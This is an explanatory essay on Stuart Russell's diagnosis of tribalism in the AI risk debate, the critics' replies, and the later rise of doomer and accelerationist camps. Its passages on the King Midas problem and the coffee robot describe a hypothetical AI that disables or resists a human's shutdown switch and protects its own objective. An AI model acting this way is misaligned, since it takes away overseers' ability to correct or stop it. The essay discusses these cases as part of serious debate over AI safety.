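# Tribalism in the AI Risk Debate: Stuart Russell's Diagnosis and What Followed

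## What did Stuart Russell mean by tribalism in the AI debate?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 1,500 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In October 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers on what might follow if AI research reached its goal. Russell (2019) argued that machines may one day make far better decisions than people in the real world, and that nobody yet knows how people can keep power over machines more capable than they are. He calls this the problem of control, and argued that work on it should start well before such machines exist.

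The passage on tribalism takes up about a page and a half in the sixth of ten chapters. Russell used "tribalism" to mean a debate in which people defend a side, distrust the other side and refuse to concede its reasonable points. He believed the debates over nuclear power, genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and fossil fuels had become tribal, and he feared the AI debate would too, splitting into pro-AI and anti-AI camps.

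Russell wrote as an AI researcher with a stake in the field. In April 2014 he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published a review of the film *Transcendence* that warned about superintelligent AI, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human abilities across most tasks that matter. Russell writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

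### Gorillas and King Midas

In chapter 5, Russell defines the "gorilla problem" as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines much more intelligent than they are (page 132). The name refers to what happened to gorillas. Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them.

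This is an analogy, and it doesn't explain how the loss of control would happen. Russell admits on page 135 that someone with nothing else to go on has only one plausible response, trying to ban general-purpose, human-level AI. He recoils from a ban and also doubts it would work. He puts the value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars. Progress comes largely from mathematics done on whiteboards around the world, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid.

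The "King Midas problem" does supply a mechanism. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. A machine built to pursue a fixed objective will pursue the one people gave it, even if they left something out, and the omission does more harm the more capable the machine is. Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a fast chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. People may also be unable to switch the system off, because even a machine built to fetch coffee can work out that it will fail if it is switched off.

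The gorilla problem, that machines smarter than us would exist, naturally leads people to argue for or against building them. The Midas problem, that a machine's objective may be badly stated, raises the engineering question of how to build them. On page 155 Russell claims that solving the Midas problem also solves the gorilla problem, because a machine with the right objective never comes into conflict with people. This is why he thinks the two camps have no need to exist.

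### The puzzle that tribalism explains

In Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", Russell sorts the replies he has heard into denial (there is no real problem), deflection (there is a problem, but people should not work on it or should not mention it) and the quick fix (we can just switch the AI off or put it in a box). Some of the denials are very weak. Well-known AI researchers, whom he declines to name, have told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world, or that nobody worries about proving that horses are safe. He allows that reasonable objections to his view could exist but says he has yet to see one.

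Russell is trying to explain why clever people who think hard for a living make arguments about AI risk that an undergraduate could refute. His most general answer is in the section headed "Tribalism", which comes after the deflections and before the quick fixes.

Russell begins with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country has outlawed mechanical devices after a civil war between machinists and anti-machinists. The anti-machinists fear that machines will improve until people rank below them, as animals now rank below people. The machinists' only serious reply is that machines are extra limbs of the human body. Russell reduces the quarrel to two positions, one holding that the risk is minimal or nonexistent and the other that only destroying every machine will remove it. He blames this "premature and false dichotomy" on a focus on the gorilla problem. Neither side tries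 to work out how people could keep machines and stay in charge of them.

Then comes the history. Nuclear power, GMOs and fossil fuels, he writes on page 159, all "succumbed to tribalism". He grants that the course and outcome of each dispute differed, but he sees the same three symptoms in all of them:

- mutual distrust and denigration;
- irrational arguments;
- a refusal to concede any reasonable point that might favor the other tribe.

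Tribalism takes a different form on each side. Supporters of a technology deny or conceal its risks and call their critics Luddites, after the English textile workers who fought the introduction of machinery in the early nineteenth century. Opponents become convinced that the problems are unsolvable.

Russell offers little argument for this history. He cites no source for it and covers all three disputes in a few sentences. He discusses nuclear power at greater length two pages earlier, but there he attributes its decline to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and doesn't mention tribes. The two accounts could both be true, since an industry that hides its risks is more likely to have accidents, but Russell doesn't make that connection himself. Research on the three disputes can help show whether public opinion on these technologies really splits by group.

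People sometimes paraphrase the refusal to concede points to the other side as the complaint that everyone judges arguments by team rather than by merit. That is a fair reading, but the wording is not Russell's and the meaning is slightly different, because a person can see that the other side has a point and still decline to say so in public. Russell comes close to the "team" idea elsewhere in the chapter, where he says that researchers who dismiss warnings by replying that they are the experts are trying to refute a message by delegitimizing the messengers (p. 153).

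Russell's remarks about traitors suggest that by tribalism he meant public silence at least as much as private bias. He gives no examples, but a reactor engineer who admits that a safety system is inadequate would, to her colleagues, be helping the enemy. A campaigner against coal who says that carbon capture might make some plants tolerable would also be betraying his side, because his allies have come to regard the technology itself as evil, whatever its effects. Presumably such people learn to keep quiet, or they leave. Either way, the most extreme members end up speaking for each tribe, and they are the people the other side is least likely to listen to.

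Tribalism does more damage in the camp that favors a technology, because most of the people qualified to fix the technology usually belong to that camp. Russell therefore thinks it "particularly unfortunate" when that camp treats candor as betrayal. If reactor designers silence colleagues who point out a flaw, the reactor stays flawed, which is worse than losing some of the compromises that an anti-nuclear movement might have reached had it not silenced its moderates.

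Russell was not alone in seeing a parallel with GMOs. By his account, advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, invited him to 10 Downing Street in 2016 because they feared that the AI debate was starting to resemble the European debate over genetically modified crops, which they thought had led to premature and overly restrictive rules on production and labeling. Russell writes that their concerns "had some validity", but his own fear was that researchers would come to regard concern about risk as hostility to the field. He points out that a physicist who worries about nuclear war or a badly designed reactor is not "anti-physics".

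### Three examples from AI

The evidence that AI was heading the same way is earlier in the chapter, where Russell blames tribalism for specific statements by particular people.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence is a long-term Stanford University project that tracks AI's effects on society. A panel of seventeen wrote in the summary of the project's first major report, *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell was astonished because, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

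On pages 149 and 150, Russell suspects two motives for the panel's claim. One is the wish to make the gorilla problem go away, since it is an uncomfortable thought for an AI researcher. The other is tribalism, which he describes here as the instinct "to circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. He notes how odd it is to defend AI by predicting that it will fail. A shorter version, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in the same month as the book. It leaves out the discomfort and calls tribalism "the main reason", though still only as a suspicion. Russell offers no testimony from anyone on the panel in either version, and critics have objected to this sort of inference about motives.

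The sentence is also weaker than Russell's account of it. The AI100 panel wrote "probably" and was referring to a race of robots, in a paragraph complaining about Hollywood. Its subject was life in a typical North American city up to 2030. Russell quotes the sentence in full on page 149, but his paraphrase drops the "probably" and says the researchers called such AI impossible, though his endnote says "probably impossible". His complaint that the panel gave no argument is better supported. The closest thing to one in the summary is the observation that no "general purpose" AI currently exists, which has no bearing on whether one could.

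Russell's next example is the Luddite Award, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give each year for the worst anti-technology ideas. The 2015 award went to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". On page 154, Russell remarks that this is a strange definition of a Luddite, since it includes Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Marvin Minsky, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He attributes the episode to "tribalism in defense of technological progress".

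Russell leaves out some details that complicate his account. According to ITIF (2016), the winner was chosen from ten nominees in a month-long public vote, in which the alarmists took 27 percent. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, and credited Musk with funding AI safety research. He accused them of having "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse, and said they might scare away funding. The foundation therefore did concede a point, contrary to the third symptom. But "aid and comfort" comes from the US Constitution's definition of treason, and the complaint fits the pattern Russell describes, in which a pioneer of technology speaks frankly about a danger and his own side accuses him of helping the enemy. The ITIF list had also already grouped AI risk with GMOs, since its other nominees included a group fighting genetically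 modified food, along with campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", a cause in which Russell himself was active.

The last example is the reply that people who warn about AI ignore its benefits, which Russell files under "whataboutery" on page 157. He quotes two people. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had written that gloomy predictions often overlook how AI could help prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, in a public dispute with Musk in July 2017, had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick. Russell calls it a tribal notion that anyone who mentions a risk is "against AI". He also argues that if AI had no benefits, nobody would spend money on it and there would be no danger to discuss. People will not get those benefits, he adds, if they fail to deal with the risks. He thinks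 nuclear power shows this, because the world has commissioned new plants since 1990 at about a tenth of the rate before Chernobyl.

The answer is sound, I would say of the logic, but the Zuckerberg quotation is a trimmed one.

The World Economic Forum (2017) published a longer extract of Zuckerberg's remarks, in which he first grants that people can use any technology for good or bad and need to take care over how they build it. He then criticizes "people who are arguing for slowing down the process of building AI". Some people do hold that position, and it was fair to argue against it. His argument became tribal when he treated wanting to slow AI down as opposing AI altogether. Musk denigrated him in return by saying that his understanding of the subject was "limited".

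Russell and Etzioni had argued before. In November 2016, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared the argument about AI's benefits to scolding nuclear engineers who study meltdowns for forgetting about cheap electricity. The larger disagreement was over a survey. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent chose an answer of more than 25 years. He took this to mean that they saw no threat. Russell had given that answer himself, so Etzioni was in effect counting him on the opposing side.

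The exchange ended better than the theory of tribalism would predict. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had set out the case for concern about AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Etzioni's article quoted an anonymous colleague who likened him to Donald Trump. In a response printed below Dafoe and Russell's piece, Etzioni apologized for the comparison and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

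All three examples come from the pro-AI side. Russell describes an illness of both tribes on page 159, but for the anti-AI tribe he offers only Butler's fictional machine-breakers, perhaps because there were few real members to quote in 2019.

### Owning the risks

Russell's remedy is for AI researchers to "own the risks and work to mitigate them" (p. 160). He argues that the risks are "neither minimal", as one tribe believes, "nor insuperable", as the other does.

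Russell thinks owning the risks takes more than admitting them. He wants to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. In chapter 7 he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behavior. This objective gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off, because it infers that they would do so only if it were about to do something they did not want. If the design works, researchers can take the danger seriously and keep building AI without anyone having to change sides.

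The chapter contains one precedent for scientists behaving this way, although Russell uses it to make a different point. In the early 1970s, biologists who were splicing genes from one organism into another began to worry that their work might endanger health and ecosystems. They met twice at Asilomar in California, paused the experiments, and wrote safety guidelines matched to the risk of each kind of work. Russell calls the lesson for AI mixed, because gene editing in humans is a specific procedure that regulators can identify, and general-purpose AI is not.

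Russell offers less to people outside the laboratories. He does not explain how a camp can stop punishing members it sees as traitors, or what the anti-technology side should do. He seems to have hoped that the gap between the sides was small enough for technical work to close. Near the end of the chapter he quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who joked that skeptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, with no panic and no ban, and differ only in which part they say first.

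Russell is inconsistent about how tribal the debate had become. On page 160 he describes it as "in danger of becoming tribal", but ten pages later he urges readers not to "continue the descent into tribal name-calling", as though it were well under way. His article in *IEEE Spectrum* mentions only the descent. It omits Erewhon, the three symptoms, the traitors and the faults of the anti-technology side, so engineers who read only the article encountered tribalism just as an explanation of why other AI researchers were wrong.

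## How have critics and supporters answered his diagnosis?

Few critics or supporters seem to have directly answered Russell's claim that the debate was turning tribal. People who reviewed *Human Compatible* or argued with Russell disputed whether superintelligent AI is possible, whether it would be dangerous, and how much attention it deserves. They were responding to his case for taking the risk seriously. His claim about tribalism is about why people argue as they do, and it could be true even if AI posed no risk. Some of these responses are still relevant to it.

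### Three reviews

The warmest review came from Scott Alexander, the blogger whose joke about skeptics and believers Russell had quoted. In a 2020 book review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander concluded that Russell had not been too hard on the skeptics, because Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. Russell argues only that if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and that maybe we should worry about this. He does not assume that AI will improve overnight or build swarms of tiny robots. Alexander thought that anyone denying so modest a claim had to rely on strained arguments, and that Russell treated those arguments with "the contempt they deserve".

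Alexander endorsed Russell's harshness but did not comment on his explanation, though he reprinted the sentence about tribalism in the stronger wording that calls it the main reason. The harshness is a little awkward in a chapter that lists mutual denigration as a symptom of tribalism, and Alexander described this part of the book as slightly "troll-ish".

If his joke was accurate, and both sides wanted only a couple of bright people on the problem, it could support Russell's diagnosis or undercut it. People who want the same thing and still quarrel must be quarreling about something else, and loyalty is a plausible candidate. But if nobody wanted a ban, there was no anti-AI camp, and Russell was describing a conflict between two sides when only one of them existed. The second reading fits 2019 better, when Russell and his allies wanted a research program. Agreement about what to do next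 can also hide a large disagreement about how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks it remote might hire two researchers as insurance, and someone who thinks it likely might hire the same two because nobody else is available.

Kanta Dihal, who led a University of Cambridge project on how people imagine AI, reviewed Russell's book for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020). She praised the book's explanations, but her main complaint was that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about pressing matters such as algorithmic injustice. She accepted that a couple of bright people should work on superintelligence, but stressed that it should be only a couple. She wanted the chapter on the debate to address whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already threatens the climate, physical safety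 and privacy. She thought superintelligence was a much smaller risk to the next generation than catastrophic warming or a world war, though she gave no estimate for any of them.

Dihal was right about the omission. Russell does list "the importance of doing something else entirely" among the arguments for inaction (p. 154), but in the pages on whataboutery he answers only people who bring up AI's benefits. Calling Dihal's question a deflection would also prejudge it, since attention and money are limited and somebody has to divide them. She fits neither of his camps, because she calls herself a skeptic about superintelligence but is plainly not defending the AI industry. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's present social effects and those worried about its future power, a division that Russell did not anticipate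 in his warning.

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature*. In extracts reprinted by Book Marks, a site that collects reviews, he praises Russell's treatment of present misuses of AI but finds his account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Leslie argues that Russell defines intelligence as skill at achieving objectives, then comes close to admitting that intelligence involves more than that. If Leslie is right, a researcher could doubt that superhuman AI makes sense because the concept is muddled, rather than out of loyalty to the field. That would be a rival answer to Russell's question of why clever people dismiss the risk, though it would not excuse the weakest replies he collected, such as the one about calculators.

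Leslie also argued that the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of AI, who work from a misguided definition of intelligence that Russell shares. He was faulting Russell for having too much faith in technology, whereas the Luddite Award had gone to people with Russell's worries for being against it.

Dihal and Leslie also complained that Russell says too little about the good AI is already doing, for instance in weather forecasting and disease detection. Etzioni and Zuckerberg had said something similar, and Russell had detected tribalism in it. But Dihal and Leslie are critics of the industry, so the complaint can't always be tribal.

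### LeCun and the coffee robot

Direct arguments are a better test of motive than reviews, because each party has to respond to the other. In 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't fear the Terminator", a short article in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which humans got from evolution and which doesn't have to be built into a machine. Russell answered on Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, moderated the discussion. The exchange survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on and gain power, since both help it reach the goal.

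Russell proposed a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human nearby may switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch off the robot with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. However small *p* is, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody programmed in hatred or a survival instinct.

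LeCun disputed that anyone would build such a robot, though not the arithmetic. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid", he wrote, to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, or to leave themselves no way of adding safeguards later. He compared the worry to pointing out that cars without brakes will kill people. If the safeguards failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, because specialized machines beat general ones. Zador attacked the assumption that a robot could harm people without risking retaliation. In the toy problem, if pressing the button brings a chance *q* of losing the coffee to retaliation, the robot should press it only when *q* is smaller than *p*.

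Russell first replied to Zador sarcastically, asking whether 2 + 2 was no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. His better reply was that engineers leave out the brakes all the time, because the standard way of building AI assumes a fixed and known objective. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier, Russell said this supported his argument, since a sophisticated company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable because the company had corrected the bad side effects after they appeared, as makers of early jetliners did after wings fell off.

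By the end, LeCun had listed what he thought they agreed on: nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, and must do so when harm appears. They still disagreed about the chance of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people "(somehow)" could not modify.

They were talking past each other over that "somehow." A robot whose only objective is coffee has the same reason to stop people from rewriting that objective as it has to stop them from switching it off, because either would mean less coffee. Russell's example therefore explains how an objective could become hard to modify, but he never put it to LeCun in those terms. LeCun assumed that engineers would keep direct access to the machine's objective, which would make the machine easier to correct than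 a person or a company. Bengio thought they disagreed partly because LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and Russell was not.

The two sides disagree over premises, namely how careful engineers are, how much warning a failure would give, and how much risk is tolerable. Loyalty may have influenced LeCun's defense of Facebook, his employer, but he applied the same principle of correcting mistakes as they appear to governments and aircraft. LeCun also complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*, where Russell had said that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". The thread therefore shows some of the denigration on Russell's list of symptoms, but LeCun was willing to concede points and listed his agreements. A later *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, by someone who mostly sided with Russell and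 Bengio, found good points on both sides and a great deal of confusion.

### Pinker in 2020

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, is one of the skeptics Russell criticizes by name. The two men talked in June 2020 on a podcast episode, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Pinker's central argument resembled LeCun's. He argued that the frightening stories involve a machine with a single goal, such as curing cancer, which it pursues by giving people tumors to experiment on. Even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine, he reasoned, so a machine that ignored everything but its goal would be unintelligent by definition.

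Russell accused Pinker of attacking a series of straw men. Pinker replied that he had taken the cancer example from Russell's own book. Russell then answered that the number of goals does not matter. A thousand goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and the list of goals will still leave something out. Nobody lists the color of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be upset if a machine turned it orange. A powerful optimizer will tend to push whatever is missing from the list to an extreme if doing so helps achieve the listed goals.

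Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community. When asked to bet, Russell said he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because early warnings would probably lead people to make it safe or restrict it. Pinker closed by saying that most of his assessment agreed with Russell's, which suggests that the two men were not simply defending camps.

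Russell and Pinker also drew opposite lessons from the history on which Russell's diagnosis rests. Russell again blamed the decline of nuclear power on neglect of its risks, while Pinker blamed irrational fear. Pinker said vivid accidents had stoked that fear even though burning fossil fuels kills far more people, and that worst-case fears had also held back genetically modified crops. On his account, excessive warnings can do damage, so a person may want to play down an unlikely danger without belonging to any tribe.

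Russell also mentioned that a former president of the main American association of AI researchers had written that five years earlier everyone thought Russell was nuts, and that Russell had been right. This counts against a gloomy view of his colleagues, because researchers who judged warnings purely by which side they came from would not have changed their minds like that.

### Is the diagnosis an attack on motives?

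Critics could easily object that Russell breaks his own rule against discrediting the messenger when he attributes his opponents' statements to discomfort and tribal instinct.

Russell's best defense is that he generally shows a claim is wrong before he asks why clever people believed it. That is legitimate, though it would be a fallacy to offer their motives as proof that the claim is wrong. Before he questions the AI100 panel's motives, he asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He sets aside the "tribal notion" in Zuckerberg's remark and gives two reasons why the argument fails without it. His refutations do not depend on the chapter's references to tribalism.

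This defense does not address how the diagnosis affects readers. Someone who has learned that skeptics are defending their own group has a reason to discount the next skeptic before hearing the argument. Russell adds to that temptation by saying he has yet to see a reasonable objection.

Another complaint is that Russell infers a motive from the AI100 panel's failure to give an argument, when a short summary may leave out arguments for lack of room. But he also has stronger evidence. AI researchers had spent decades arguing against philosophers and mathematicians who said intelligent machines were impossible, yet the panel made a similar claim just as outsiders began to call such machines dangerous. A convenient change of mind is some evidence of a motive, but Russell shows the change only for the field as a whole. He would need earlier statements by the panel's own members to show that any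 of them had changed position, and even then he could not tell tribalism apart from the discomfort he also suspects.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, used timing to answer people who attribute warnings about AI to self-interest. Cynics had suggested that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, to distract from present harms, or to bring in regulation that would shut out competitors. Alexander pointed out that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. He added that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. The leaders' commercial interests cannot have produced a belief they already held, though those interests may still affect how loudly they state it.

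Pinker has also explained believers in AI risk by their community. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted him as saying that the community that fears AI shares a "bad epistemic habit" and many members with parts of the rationalist movement, whose members try to reason more accurately, and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their resources. The habit was piling one dubious assumption on another. Readers can check the argument for that fault in reasoning, but shared membership is no evidence that the argument is bad.

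Russell's AI examples are also one-sided. He could fairly answer that he was writing partly to persuade his own profession, where he thought tribalism did the most harm. That justifies his emphasis, but it does not give him evidence about the other side. His AI examples support only the claim that some of AI's builders and promoters react defensively to warnings, which is narrower than the claim he makes.

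### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Six years after his conversation with Russell, Pinker got into a much angrier argument with Alexander. On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" enough and challenged him to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy.

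Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce a complicated question to two sides and reward the better put-down, and that the result depends on who attends. He apologized for any offense, praised Alexander's integrity, and denied having called him names. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doomer scenarios, and asked Alexander not to take an attack on an idea as an attack on a person.

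Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that such debates are bad for finding the truth, but wrote that he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonorable. He wanted to read it to Pinker on a stage and ask "Really?" after each sentence. But he promised to answer Pinker's arguments before impugning his honor.

One of Pinker's arguments was that intelligence is not a quantity that can be increased without limit. He held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that his case needs nothing more philosophical than this. The models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, so these skills seem to improve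 together.

Alexander also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had disagreed over whether larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by the time Alexander wrote, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This argument is about Pinker himself, but it is fair because a forecaster's past errors bear on his next forecast, whereas the sex and living arrangements of Pinker's opponents are irrelevant to theirs.

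On November 23, Pinker (2026) answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He titled its opening part "Really? Really?", a phrase of Alexander's, and used it against *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had coauthored. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker observed that 2027, the year the forecasters had thought most likely, was about six weeks away. He also reported that their median dates were somewhat later, which suggests he wanted to do more than score points.

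Four days later, Robbins (2026) judged the dispute in the voice of Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Robbins's Rand told both men they agreed that AI was dangerous, that governments should regulate it, and that nobody should ban it, and that they disagreed only about the nature of the machine. This repeats Alexander's old joke, with regulation in place of the couple of bright people. The disagreement was still sizable, since Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

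## How did "doomers" and "accelerationists" become opposing camps?

In 2019 few people called themselves accelerationists about AI, and "doomer" was internet slang for a fatalist of any kind. By September 2026 the news agency AFP was using both words for opposing sides in the AI debate. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP article published by eNCA, described a debate that had "hardened into warring camps", with a cautious middle made up mostly of big technology companies.

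Accelerationists chose their own name, but "doomer" is usually a label people give to others. It covers people who want very different things, from safety testing to a worldwide ban. Studio Dirt listed the ruder terms "decels", for people who want to slow technology down, and "safetycels", for people who want safety to come first.

### A movement with an opponent

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke, but it also had a theory behind it. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, someone calling himself Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, and several readers asked what it was. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded the computing company Extropic. The name "effective accelerationism" plays on effective altruism (EA), the movement that had done the most to fund work on AI risk.

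That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) supplied the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and they regard life and intelligence as products of that tendency. They see companies and states as larger organisms competing for resources, and so describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that discovers what is useful. They also borrow the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. They argue that regulators slow this process because they work from crude models and reduce variety, so it is better to let people discover through the market what a new technology is for.

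The accelerationists' claim about markets is an old one with serious defenders. Their appeal to physics adds less than it seems to, because physical laws may favor an outcome without giving anyone a reason to help bring it about. Their argument also leaves out AI risk. Selection works by eliminating failures, and people can learn from a company's bankruptcy, but no one would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone.

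The founders of e/acc argue that intelligent machines without consciousness would lose out to conscious ones, so people need not fear a future of clever "zombies". They also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life, which some critics took to mean that they would accept human extinction. A reader commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called this reading a smear. He wrote that Verdon does not expect a murderous AI, and that the real disagreement is over whether markets make AI systems behave well. People could debate that question without asking who belongs to which side.

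But e/acc had an opponent from the start. Its founding notes contrast it with the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In a March 2023 Twitter conversation, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and his friends "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that". The investor Joe Lonsdale, who admires the movement, describes it as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers and people who oppose economic growth. Russell had described researchers uniting to defend their field when outsiders attacked it, but Verdon and his friends, most of whom posted anonymously and had no laboratory to protect, were looking for a fight.

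### Two letters

The doomer side became visible in the spring of 2023. On March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Its central argument, which most people now called doomers would accept, is that companies are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control.

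The signers wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general, and that humanity could "enjoy a flourishing future with AI". People still read the letter as an attack on the technology. Its timing did not help, because that same week Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone, wrote in *TIME* that governments should be ready to bomb a rogue data center to enforce a ban. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported on the letter and Yudkowsky's article together, and noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the letter.

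Some of those leaders did sign the next statement, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Russell signed it. So did four Anthropic founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The statement was easy to sign because it asked for no particular policy. It also strengthened the accelerationists' suspicion that AI companies warn of doom to win favorable regulation.

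### The manifesto and the boardroom

That October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave accelerationism a much larger audience. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, argued that technology is the only lasting source of economic growth because population growth and natural resources both have limits. Citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, he wrote that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. He also argued that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and disease. He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

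Delay can kill people, as it does when a good drug reaches patients late. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that come from going slowly. Suppose a year's delay causes *D* deaths, and *r* is how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The delay saves lives on balance if *r* × 8 billion is greater than *D*. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI arriving a year sooner would have saved all of them, the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. An accelerationist can reply that slowing down doesn't reduce the risk, or raises it by handing the lead to someone worse, in which case the calculation favors speed. People can disagree in good faith about the size of *r*, but calling delay murder doesn't help anyone estimate *r*.

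Andreessen also named enemies, which according to Prospect included the ideas of "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". This list grouped together people who had been criticizing one another for years. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* called the opponent he described a straw man, since most critics of the industry like technology well enough. Its author still expected to be called a "decel".

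A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. AFP describes the episode as a coup by "safety-focused colleagues", and both camps tended to remember it that way. Accelerationists concluded that people worried about doom would wreck a successful company, while many on the safety side concluded that no board could restrain such a company. But the board had publicly complained about Altman's lack of candor, and a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized in March 2024, found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. The review was done for the company that had taken Altman back, so the board's motives remain uncertain.

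By June 2024, even the word "safety" had become suspect. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone endorses but uses to mean different things.

### Russell and the bans

In 2019 Russell mocked critics who concluded from "someone is discussing risks" that "they want a ban" (pp. 154–155). Since then several people who discuss the risks have asked for bans, and Russell has signed some of their statements.

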